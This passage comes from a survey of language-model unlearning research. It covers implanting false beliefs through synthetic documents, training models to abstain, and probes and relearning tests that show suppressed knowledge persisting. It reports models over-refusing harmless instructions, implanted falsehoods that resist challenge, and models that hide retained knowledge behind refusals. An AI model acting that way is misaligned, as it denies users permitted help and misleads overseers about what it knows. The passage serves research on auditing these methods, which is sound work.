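MEOW used no retain set, and the model's general usefulness fell only from 0.62 to between 0.51 and 0.54. Gu, Huang and colleagues attribute DPO's low scores to a mismatch between its refusals and the retrained model's answers. DPO also had a real defect, because it made the model refuse so many other questions that its usefulness fell almost to zero in the two larger tests. Still, MEOW, which teaches falsehoods, got the highest forget quality, as one would expect when the retrained model also tends to state falsehoods.

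### How deeply implanted beliefs hold

MEOW changes the answers to a set of questions. Other researchers use *synthetic document finetuning* to make a model treat a false claim as true wherever it is relevant. They train the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true. They usually do this to study the model's behaviour, for example by making it act as if nobody were testing it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, note that others have also used the technique to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and researchers have tried false documents about biological threats.

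In this work, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as if the claim were true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* cautions that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could simply check. It describes measurement as the main problem in this research.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, proposed measuring whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally like a true one. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One was that cakes bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

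For most kinds of claim, the trained models used the false version even in tasks that didn't ask about it directly. To test the cake claim, for example, the researchers asked for smart-oven code and for an estimate of a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Simply instructing a model to accept a claim worked about as well in these tasks, but not when someone challenged the claim.

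The trained models mostly kept asserting the implanted claims when challenged. In one test, the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, which lowered its agreement with the claims only slightly. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns, and the trained models often argued back, citing details from the invented background story. In a separate test on a Qwen model, letting the model reason for longer made no consistent difference. ReVa's admissions of ignorance, by comparison, became less frequent under repeated questioning. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but a well-implanted falsehood can evidently be more stable than a trained "I don't know".

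Plausibility mattered a great deal, and claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle. For example, the model used a false inverse cube law of gravity when solving physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

The internal evidence is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most far-fetched claims, the probes usually classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find any consistent difference between true and false statements, including the implanted ones. These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events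 after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe that can separate two groups doesn't prove that the model disbelieves one of them. Slocum and colleagues found that the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect the probe used this difference.

Implanting a belief can override a fact without removing it, and none of these measurements shows that the original fact was removed. In one transcript, the Qwen model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes before deciding on 450°F. If the fact had been a private address, the model would have disclosed it even though its final answer was wrong.

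The training can also affect knowledge unrelated to the claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including made-up ones such as a substance called "orrenite". Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

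Sutradhar and Roger's own approach did less damage of this kind. They used documents about many different claims to train one model to accept whatever statement appears in a marked part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, the model was tested with simple questions about claims it had not seen in training. It acted on the false statement without citing the prompt as its source 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it held to the false statements less firmly than models trained on a single claim.

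When this model accepted a false statement, it sometimes invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger observe that models trained on a single claim confabulate similarly. A developer who replaces one fact this way should therefore expect the model to make up related claims too, and could miss them by testing only the original fact.

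## Methods that aim for honest abstention

Other researchers want a model that gives neither the fact nor a substitute for it. Chen and colleagues call their goal "honest ignorance", meaning that the model has lost the knowledge and says so when asked. In Gu and colleagues' tests, RMU removed knowledge without making the model admit ignorance, while plain "I don't know" tuning made it admit ignorance without removing the knowledge. An audit, *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), found that the knowledge was easier to extract after refusal-based methods than after preference-based methods, the family that includes NPO.

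### Why the right answer should not come last

Chen and colleagues study models that answer questions about pictures, and they set three conditions for honest ignorance. When a tester forces the model to choose among options, the right one should have no detectable advantage. The model should abstain on the forget set but not on the retain set. Its performance on retained and general knowledge should stay about the same as before unlearning.

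The condition on forced choices rules out a score of zero as well as a high score. Suppose a tester asks where Maren Oskeld was born and offers Tromsø, Aarhus, Bergen and Odense. If unlearning has made the model rank the right answer last on every question, anyone who sees the probabilities can find the answer by picking the least likely option, even though the model's score of 0% looks like perfect forgetting.

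In general, let $p_r$ be the share of questions on which the right option has rank $r$ among the four. Someone who always picks the option at rank $r$ is right with frequency $p_r$, so the best such rule scores

$$\max(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The rule gives an advantage unless the right option is equally likely to have any rank. Chance is an imperfect stand-in for a retrained model here, since a model that had never seen a person might still guess their occupation from a photograph slightly better than chance.

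### Separate training for knowledge and refusal

The experiments use MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark with 500 invented people, each with a face, a biography and a set of questions. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on these profiles, then trained them with three losses at once to unlearn 5% of the people.

One loss suppresses the answer by applying NPO's loss only to the tokens that carry the fact, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". Because it is computed on the true answer and not on the model's reply, it keeps working after the model has learned to refuse. However, like NPO's loss, it has no built-in stopping point, so only experiments could show whether the right answer would become the model's lowest-ranked answer.

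Another loss trains the model to refuse questions from the forget set. The model writes eight replies to each question. A frozen copy of the original model gets the same question and an instruction saying that it has no information about this person and should reply only that it doesn't know. At each token in the eight replies, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. This therefore corrects the model partway through replies in which it has already begun to leak or invent something.

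The copy can still produce the answer, though. If a reply already contains "Jasper", the copy tends to continue with "Norwood" despite the instruction. The researchers therefore delete the answer's tokens from the copy's probabilities and rescale the rest. *DUET* (2026) uses a similar teacher for text models, instructing it to answer as if it had never known about Harry Potter. Combining several teachers worked less well than using one whose behaviour was clear.

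The last loss protects retained knowledge. The frozen copy now receives the correct answer to a retained question and guides the model towards it. Training uses four retained questions for every one from the forget set.

### Results when the model cannot refuse

Chen and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model 120 multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people, first allowing refusals and then requiring a letter answer. They compared their method with two controls that leave the weights unchanged. One adds an instruction to reply "I don't know". The other, steering, adds a fixed "refusal" vector to the model's activations.

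| Model | Replied exactly "I don't know" (%) | Right when refusal was allowed (%) | Right when it was not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 61.67 | 64.17 |
| Instruction only | 100 | 0 | 43.33 |
| Steering | 92.5 | 0 | 45.83 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 70 | 5 | 15.83 |

With refusal allowed, both controls look perfect. Without it, they choose the right answer far more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

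In the controls, steering cut the model's advantage over chance from 39 percentage points to 21 without removing any knowledge. A fall to chance on this test is therefore encouraging but doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

The rankings give more detail than accuracy:

| Rank of the right option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 77 | 31 | 11 | 1 | 1.47 |
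| After unlearning | 19 | 36 | 36 | 29 | 2.63 |

Random ranking would put about 30 questions in each column, with a mean of 2.5. The mean alone would be weak evidence, because a model that ranked the right option first half the time and last the other half would also average 2.5. The counts rule out that pattern, since the right option came last on 29 questions. Picking the least likely option is therefore no better than guessing.

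The correct answer came first on only 19 questions, and a count that low would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. This suggests slight over-suppression, although a test on all four counts together does not exclude chance ($p = 0.09$). It would be of little use to an attacker, because discarding the model's top choice and guessing among the other three is right 28% of the time. When the researchers rotated the options so that each answer appeared once in every position, accuracy was 27.71%, so a preference for certain letters may explain the low count.

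### Removing one part at a time

The researchers then retrained the 8B model with parts of the method missing. GPT-4o-mini graded the refusals from 0 to 5.

| Version | Right when refusal was not allowed (%) | Refusal quality | Retained questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.83 | 4.42 | 1.16 |
| No answer suppression | 50.00 | 4.10 | 0.53 |
| No refusal training | 58.33 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
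| Answer tokens left in the copy's probabilities | 21.67 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| No protection of retained knowledge | 8.33 | 5.00 | 100.00 |

Without answer suppression, the model refused well but still picked the right answer half the time when it had to choose, so its abstention was hiding knowledge it had kept.

The version without refusal training had a refusal score of 1.09, in the range that the grading guide assigns to wrong or unsupported guesses, and scored 4.88 out of 5 for not disclosing the true answer. It therefore seems to have mostly confabulated in conversation. Yet it chose the right option 58.33% of the time, almost as often as before unlearning, so its knowledge was largely intact.

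It also complicates the paper's account of the method. Refusal training alone lowered forced-choice accuracy by 14 points and answer suppression alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 48. Chen and colleagues call the parts complementary without explaining why the combined effect is so much larger than the sum.

### Whether the ignorance extends to new pictures

MLLMU-Bench has a separate test set about the same forgotten people, with reworded questions and altered pictures. Multiple-choice accuracy there fell much less on two of the three models:

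| Model | Forget set, before and after (%) | Test set, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.17 → 1.67 | 49.17 → 7.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.67 → 5.00 | 60.83 → 40.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.67 → 19.17 | 41.67 → 35.83 |

The 8B model scored 40%, well above chance, so it still recognized many of the answers. The 4B model's low score may largely be due to refusals, which this test allows.

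Open-ended answers on the test set changed even less. Their overlap with the true answers moved by no more than 0.03 on any of the three models, while on the forget set it fell from about 0.6 to 0.08 or lower. Refusals would have lowered the overlap sharply, so the models were probably still answering the test questions much as before.

Rewording doesn't seem to be the main cause, because accuracy stayed at 3.89% when Chen and colleagues rewrote the 8B model's forget-set questions but kept the pictures. The model may have learned to be ignorant about particular photographs more than about the people in them. The researchers' probes found no evidence of concealed or recoverable knowledge, but they ran those probes on the forget set.

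The refusal scores also need caution. GPT-4o-mini graded only 50 replies per model, and its average for the full method ranged from 4.42 to 5.00. The scale comes from *ASRU* (Guang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports scores from several judges for the method it introduces. That method scored 2.98 for refusal quality from GPT-4o-mini, 2.07 from GPT-5.1, 1.30 from Claude 4.5 and 2.33 from human raters. All three AI judges still ranked it first, so comparisons between methods are more reliable than the scores themselves.

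In these runs, the older suppression methods failed mainly by revealing the true answer, although Chen and colleagues present them as prone to hallucination. On the 8B model, NPO scored 0.22 out of 5 for withholding the true answer. A model that invented answers would have scored high on that measure.

### Using ignorance the model already shows

Many chat models already admit ignorance when someone asks about an imaginary country. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) average the model's activations on such questions, subtract the average on the forget set, and train one layer to shift forget-set activations by the difference. They choose the layer by looking for replies that resemble "I don't have access to this information" and do not cite danger or ethics, so they are aiming for an admission of ignorance rather than a policy refusal.

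In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the question is the effective date of a contract between two invented companies. The model unlearned with their method replies that it cannot determine the date, while the NPO model and the retrained model both give false dates. Shen and colleagues describe a retrained model as one that communicates its inability to respond, but their retrained Llama 2 did not do so here. Their method also depends on the original model's ability to express ignorance.

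### Rewarding refusals

Reinforcement learning is another way to teach abstention. The model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2025) applies this to RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge of real people such as Stephen King. A reply to a question about King gets half a point for matching a refusal template and half for naming him. "Near-miss" questions replace King with a permitted person such as J.K. Rowling, and replies to them get half a point for not refusing and half for resembling the original model's answer.

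Models rarely refuse on their own, so the researchers first trained them on refusals so that there would be some for the reward to reinforce. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct answers.

| Llama 3 8B | Forget set (lower is better) | Neighbouring knowledge (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Refusal training only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Refusal training, then reinforcement | 27.7 | 73.7 |
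| The same without near-miss questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

The near-miss questions prevented the model from refusing almost everything, but the full method still lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge by 14 points. A refusal lowers the overlap whether or not the model has lost any knowledge, so neither the reward nor the forget score depends on that loss.

Guang and colleagues combined steering with reinforcement and found that each did little alone. Average response quality was 0.38 with steering only, 0.27 with reinforcement only and 3.01 with both. Leaving out the near-miss examples raised quality to 4.18 but cut accuracy on retained questions from 53.74% to 28.95%.

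The choice of reward matters a great deal. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained Qwen models on RWKU questions with four different rewards. They hoped for something other than refusal, namely a useful answer about the broader topic that leaves out the forgotten details. A separate AI judge labelled replies to new questions, and one reply could receive several labels. These are the medians over ten people for the 3B model:

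| What the reward favours | Useful on the broader topic (%) | Leaks the knowledge (%) | Refuses or avoids the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden words | 60.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| No forbidden words and no refusal | 95.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 |
| A broad answer, as graded by a language model | 98.3 | 1.7 | 82.5 |
| Refusal | 6.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

All four rewards improved the benchmark's forget score, so that score could not have distinguished a model that refused everything from one that gave broad answers. Without preliminary training, no 7B run learned from the reward for broad answers, because the model almost never produced a suitable reply to reinforce. The judge had no label for false statements, so some of the broad answers that looked useful may contain made-up claims.

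### Empty answers from diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) trained two such models, LLaDA and Dream, to forget authors from TOFU.

An earlier method for these models pulled the model's probabilities towards those of a frozen copy that couldn't see the question. That copy could still see some words of the answer. Garber and Tirer hide the whole answer from it as well, and they reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Let $q$ be the model's probability for a memorized token and $a$ the frozen copy's, with $Q$ and $A$ the full distributions. The gradient on that token's logit is

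$$q\left(\log\frac{q}{a}-\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert A)\right)\ \text{in the old order, and}\quad q-a\ \text{in the new one.}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the divergence approaches $\log(1/a)$ and the old gradient vanishes, so training stalls on the best-memorized tokens. The new gradient instead approaches $1-a$. On LLaDA, 92.2% of the answer tokens started with a probability above 0.9. After nine rounds of training, 35.5% were still above 0.9 with the old order and 8.5% with the new one.

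The resulting models usually gave empty replies to questions about the forgotten material. On TOFU, LLaDA did so for 71.8% of forget-set questions and Dream for 99.0%, compared with at most 0.5% of other questions. On RWKU, the share was only 35–60%. Directly training the models to give empty answers caused more leakage and more damage to retained knowledge.

Garber and Tirer argue that silence is safer than noise or a fluent falsehood, because an empty reply can neither leak nor mislead. With the earlier method, one garbled answer about the author Ji-Yeon Park leaked her true birthplace, "in Seoul, South Korea", and a fluent one misled by giving her name as Ji-Ho Lee. Their argument holds for an empty reply, but they also suggest that a developer could display "I don't know" in its place, which would be true only if the model had lost the knowledge. There is some evidence that it had, since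 the probability of the true answers fell from 0.337 to 0.008 on LLaDA and from 0.837 to 0.001 on Dream. Without a retrained model for comparison, though, those figures could also indicate over-suppression.

### Refusing harmless questions

The scores for refusal quality do not penalize a model for refusing questions it should answer. Chen and colleagues' version without protection for retained knowledge scored a perfect 5.00 while refusing every question about that knowledge. Their full method refused only 1.16% of those questions, but the questions were all about the benchmark's invented people, so this figure doesn't show how often the method refuses ordinary requests.

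In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material with a relative of RMU that shifts activations in a chosen direction, then measured how often the models refused harmless instructions. With a random direction, the refusal rate rose by one percentage point. With a direction associated with refusal, it rose from 8.6% to 37.5% on Zephyr-7B and from 3.8% to 100% on Llama 3 8B.

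ReVa derived its direction from questions the model couldn't answer, and it left Zephyr's general-knowledge answers almost unchanged. Dang and colleagues derived their direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. This is closer to a policy refusal, which may explain the difference.

MMLU, the usual check on general ability, would not have revealed the problem. The Llama model that refused every harmless instruction scored 62.5, compared with 62.7 for the version with a random direction and 63.8 before unlearning. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, a model can score well on it while refusing every question in conversation.

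## Knowledge that remains inside unlearned models

An unlearned model may still contain the right answer even if it abstains, outputs noise or names the wrong city, because its reply depends only on the scores from the last layer. If unlearning has changed only the last few layers, the model can output Aarhus as Maren Oskeld's birthplace while its middle layers still connect her with Tromsø, the correct city.

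Even without unlearning, models can fail to express knowledge they contain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a set of logic problems and was right exactly half the time, yet a linear probe could read the correct verdict from its activations with 89.8% accuracy. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar gap after unlearning, in models that take both images and text. Of the multiple-choice questions that the unlearned models got wrong, they answered 25% correctly in all other orderings of the options. For a retrained model, the figure was 6%.

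Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Imagine that Oskeld had been born in Bergen instead, and that training and unlearning had otherwise gone the same way. If unlearning removes her birthplace, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Then removal means that

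$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A model that carefully avoids Tromsø fails this test, because in the other case it would have avoided Bergen.

### Three internal measures

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect measures. A *linear probe* takes a layer's activation $h$ at the end of a question and gives each possible city $c$ a score

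$$w_c \cdot h + b_c.$$

Researchers fit the numbers $w_c$ and $b_c$ on some people and test the probe on others. If the right city usually gets the highest score, the layer carries the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that such a result shows the information is available but doesn't show that the model uses it. The paper cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer while the model hallucinated a different one.

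The *logit lens* needs no fitting. It takes the activation from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, and feeds it into the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. The result is roughly the answer the model would have given had it stopped at that layer. If Tromsø scores well at layer 20 and badly at the last layer, the layers in between have lowered its score.

*Relearning speed* measures what remains in the weights more than in the activations. A model that retains a fact in weakened form should need less further training to state it than a model that never learned it. Any model can learn a fact eventually, so the measure is of little use without comparison to a model that was never taught the fact.

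All three produce a score for each forgotten fact, and researchers need to know whether an unlearned model's scores differ from a never-taught model's. One summary is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one score $s_M$ at random from the unlearned model and one score $s_0$ from the never-taught model. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_M > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_M = s_0).$$

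A value of 0.5 means the measure does not distinguish the models. A value near 1 means the unlearned model nearly always scores higher. A value near 0 means it nearly always scores lower, which distinguishes the models just as well.

### Models whose knowledge is known in advance

Researchers had been using these measures to tell removal from suppression without first testing them on models whose internal state they knew. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built such models. The facts were the birthplaces of 156 invented people, each drawn from a list of 12 cities. The models learned the birthplaces of 108 people and then had to forget 48 of those. The remaining 48 people, whom no model learned about, were controls.

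Kaleem used two small models, GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and a Qwen3 model with about 600 million, and made three kinds of reference from each:

- *Present.* This model learned all 108 birthplaces and never went through unlearning.
- *Absent.* This is a retrained model, trained in the same way but without the 48 people to be forgotten. Kaleem made three versions that differed only in the random element of training.
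- *Suppressed.* This model started as the present one and went through NPO, but only its upper layers could change. The lower layers still compute exactly what they did before, so the birthplaces must still be there.

To keep the comparison fair, Kaleem used the first version of each unlearned model that named the right city for at most 15% of the forgotten people, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the others, and had not become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

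The suppressed models' answers looked almost the same as the absent model's. The AUROC between them was 0.52 to 0.55 when the questions used the wording from training, and 0.51 to 0.58 when Kaleem reworded them. The first result follows largely from the set-up, because Kaleem selected models that rarely gave the right city. If each person counts only as right or wrong, accuracies of about 15% and 4% alone produce an AUROC of about 0.55. The reworded questions are a fairer test because Kaleem didn't use them to select the models.

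The internal measures separated the two kinds of model, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 1.00. On most measures, comparing one absent model with another gave AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.56, so chance differences in training don't explain the gap. Part of the separation was guaranteed, because a probe or logit lens applied to a frozen layer gets the same input as it would in the present model. But probes on the last layer, which unlearning had changed, still reached 0.81 to 0.89. The suppressed models gave wrong cities even though the right ones were still readable just before the output.

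### Probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem then applied the measures to models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, with no frozen layers. The table shows AUROCs against the absent model.

| Measure | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU (Qwen3 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.81–0.91 | 0.52–0.62 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 | 0.82 |

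NPO and RMU had removed the birthplaces, as far as the probes could detect. On Qwen3, the probes recovered the right city for 10% of the forgotten people after RMU and 11–17% after NPO, compared with 10% in the absent model. But both kinds of unlearned model relearned the birthplaces faster than the absent model in a test where the further training did not include the tested answers.

The evidence that knowledge remains is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. RMU's relearning score was 0.82, higher than that of any suppressed model, and the suppressed models certainly held the facts. NPO scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on Qwen3. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one absent model, so we don't know how much absent models differ on it. Kaleem also reports that the RMU model improved more than the present model, but the present model already held every answer and so had little room to improve.

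Kaleem suggests that unlearned models may relearn quickly because their weights stay close to the values they had when the models knew the facts, even though a linear probe can no longer read those facts from the activations. A little further training can then move the weights back. Deeb and Roger similarly note that probes on RMU models have low accuracy, yet other researchers have still recovered the knowledge. This weakens the probe evidence that Li and colleagues gave when they introduced RMU. Near-chance probe accuracy would be expected if the knowledge had been removed, but Kaleem's RMU model also had near-chance probe accuracy and still relearned quickly.

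The comparison between methods rests on a handful of runs, because few ordinary unlearning runs reached the comparison point. RMU never brought GPT-2's accuracy on the forgotten people below 99% without damaging its language too much. Gradient ascent with a retain loss failed on both models, and NPO mostly succeeded on Qwen3 only after Kaleem relaxed the limit on damage.

Kaleem also tested a rule based on how far activations move. A change counted as specific to the forgotten people if the activations for them moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. On GPT-2, a procedure that provably erases all linear information about the cities failed this test. On Qwen3, a suppressed model passed it at its last layer. The distance that activations move therefore doesn't show whether the information is gone.

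A software bug can make a test miss knowledge that a model has. In an unpublished earlier version of the study, a bug in how the program aligned questions of different lengths caused GPT-2 to process them incorrectly. Before unlearning, the model appeared to have learned only 38% of the birthplaces it was later to forget. With the bug fixed, the test showed that it had learned all of them. For one question, the probability of the correct city was about 2% with the bug and 99.9% without it.

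### When the right answer becomes too unlikely

Another measure, which requires no access to a model's internals, flagged every unlearned model in Kaleem's study. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, in units called *nats*. A difference of $d$ nats means one probability is $e^d$ times the other, so one nat is a factor of about 2.7 and ten nats is a factor of about 22,000.

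The absent models gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, or roughly 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 90,000. Both values are far below the −2.5 nats that a model would give if it spread its probability evenly over the 12 cities. The absent models must usually have put nearly all their probability on something else, most likely a wrong city, since they had been trained to complete such sentences with a city. If so, they were confidently confabulating about people they had never been trained on.

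The unlearned models went much lower still, which is over-suppression. The GPT-2 models averaged −33 and −36 nats after NPO, and the suppressed Qwen3 models averaged about −70. The AUROC against the absent model was between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model, whatever the method.

General damage to the model explains some of the fall in probability. Kaleem measured this damage using the control people, whose assigned cities no model had learned. If unlearning also lowers the probability of the control people's cities, the model has become worse at this kind of question in general. The rest of the fall is specific to the people the model was trained to forget.

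| Model | Fall for control people (nats) | Further fall for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 15.9, 16.8 | 7.8, 9.7 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 11.4, 14.6, 10.0 | 26.2, 31.5, 13.2 |
| Qwen3, RMU | 1.2 | 6.7 |

RMU did little general damage, but it made correct answers about 800 times less likely than that damage alone would have made them ($e^{6.7} \approx 812$).

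A model that never learned where someone was born has no basis for singling out the true city for a low probability. If an unlearned model does so, its weights still depend on what the answer was, so by Deeb and Roger's definition unlearning has not removed the fact. Kaleem's numbers don't quite prove that this happened, because unlearning could have lowered the probabilities of all 12 cities for the forgotten people, for instance by making the model produce noise whenever their names came up. The probabilities would then show which people were targeted for forgetting, but not where they were born. Comparing the true city with the other 11 for the same person, as Chen and colleagues did when they ranked the options, would distinguish the two cases.

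The test also requires a matched model that was never taught the knowledge. *Position* asks researchers to provide such a reference, or the best available approximation, whenever they claim to have unlearned something. Without one, they can't tell whether a log-probability of −20 is suspicious or normal.

### Knowledge that survives in other wordings

An unlearned model can also assign too high a probability to the right answer. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine small models from five families, using five random seeds for each, and produced 820 unlearned versions by several methods. For each of the 45 combinations of model and seed, they also trained a matching model without the facts to be forgotten.

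The usual test of an unlearned model is how closely its probabilities match the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. When models that looked adequate on this test were tested on the same facts in new phrasings, their loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts. This made the right answers about 17 times as likely ($e^{2.82} \approx 16.8$), with a confidence interval from about 12 to 24 times.

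Ordinary answers might not reveal knowledge of this strength. A factor of 17 would raise the probability of Tromsø only from 0.01 to 0.17, so Aarhus could still be the more likely answer.

Kaleem equates this result with over-suppression, but it goes in the opposite direction. Kaleem's unlearned models made the right answer much less likely than a never-taught model would, whereas Yang and Yeung's made it more likely. The two findings are compatible because training can make an answer much less likely in the wording it uses but barely affect it in other wordings, so one model could show both errors. In Yang and Yeung's experiments, between 77% and 87% of the models from methods that train on particular phrasings, including gradient ascent and NPO, still showed knowledge of the facts in new wording. Methods that edited the weights more directly were better at making models forget the facts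 in new wording too, but they damaged the retained facts.

Yang and Yeung had planned to certify good unlearning with fixed thresholds, and they checked these on the retrained models, which should pass. Only one in 45 passed them all. One threshold required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts, a probability of about 0.61. Even before unlearning, only 4 of the 45 original models had learned those facts well enough to meet it, and the median loss was 1.20 nats, a probability of about 0.30.

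Another threshold limited how far a model's other predictions could end up from the original model's after the researchers taught it the forgotten facts again. The extra training itself caused drift, which increased with more training. When the original model, which had forgotten nothing, received the same training, it drifted past the limit in 31 of 45 cases. An unlearned model could therefore exceed the limit for reasons unrelated to unlearning.

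A relative test worked better. It compares the model's losses on the forgotten facts with its losses on similar facts that no model has learned, adjusting for how difficult each fact was for the starting model. The original model failed the test in all 45 combinations, and the retrained model passed in 44. But passing only means that the test detected no leftover knowledge. Of the unlearned models that passed, just 28% were as close to the never-learned level as separate retrainings were to one another.

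A model can also pass output-based tests without having lost any knowledge. Yang and Yeung applied a fixed penalty to models with all their knowledge intact, targeting the answers they were supposed to forget. In 12 of 45 cases, the penalty happened to bring those answers close to the retrained model's level, and the models passed all the output tests.

The relative test does not work on TOFU, where it rejected every unlearned model. TOFU's answers follow a common style, so a retrained model can partly guess them. The retrained model's loss on the forgotten authors was about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on unrelated new questions. On TOFU, facts the model was never taught therefore cannot replace a retrained model as a baseline.

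### Recognizing what it was supposed to forget

A model may also recognize that a question concerns forgotten material without retaining the answer. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which models unlearned with gradient ascent failed to answer an ordinary question when it appeared next to one from the forget set. They conclude that these models still distinguish the forgotten data and suppress their output when it appears.

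Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measured this kind of recognition on TOFU. Their target $Y$ is whether a question belongs to the forget set. They looked at what the activations reveal about $Y$ before unlearning ($B$) and afterwards ($U$), and split the information in the unlearned model into two parts:

$$I(Y;U) = I_{\text{shared}} + I_{\text{new}}.$$

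The information about $Y$ that the unlearned model shares with the original model is called residual knowledge. It is estimated by fitting one simple classifier to each model's last layer and requiring the two classifiers to agree. Since $Y$ has only two values, residual knowledge can be at most one bit.

| Llama 8B after | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 0.32 |
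| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retraining | 0.002 |

The order was the same for the Gemma and Qwen models. All five methods had forget quality scores far above 0.05, so the usual test did not distinguish the unlearned models from a retrained model, but this test did.

These figures don't show that the authors' details survived. A model could identify Oskeld as one of the people it was trained to forget without retaining her birthplace. A model trained to abstain about some authors and answer about others has to distinguish between them. RMU's good score also calls for caution, because the estimate uses linear classifiers on activations, and Kaleem's probes gave RMU a good result even though the model relearned quickly.

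Goel and colleagues found that recognition varied by question. The classifier's probability that a question belonged to the forget set fell from 0.95 to 0.17 after unlearning for one about a popular book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but only from 0.92 to 0.85 for one about Xin Lee Williams's writing style. Making the RMU model abstain whenever both classifiers gave a high probability raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83, while making it abstain when next-token entropy was high raised it only to 0.77. This suggests that the model's uncertainty was a poor indicator of where traces of the knowledge remained.

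Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for a pattern that separates familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. They gave a model a question about, say, Harry Potter and the same question with the identifying names replaced, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference should reflect what the name adds. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many questions should point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter. One of their measures is the average squared distance between these directions after scaling each to length one,

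$$D^2 = 2 - 2\bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 when they all agree and 2 when they are at right angles.

Researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors in ten models, none of which had been trained on TOFU. The scatter was greater for the invented authors in every model, by 1.2 on average. The researchers chose the layer where the two subjects differed most, which inflates the gap, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through the model also worked.

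After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, but the geometry was nearly unchanged. RMU changed the geometry more but didn't erase it. The model evidently still treated the subject as familiar, though this doesn't establish which facts it retained. The geometry also isn't a simple measure of risk, since Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues found that greater scatter was associated with less recoverable knowledge under one kind of test and more under others.

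### Whether small models and invented facts are a good guide

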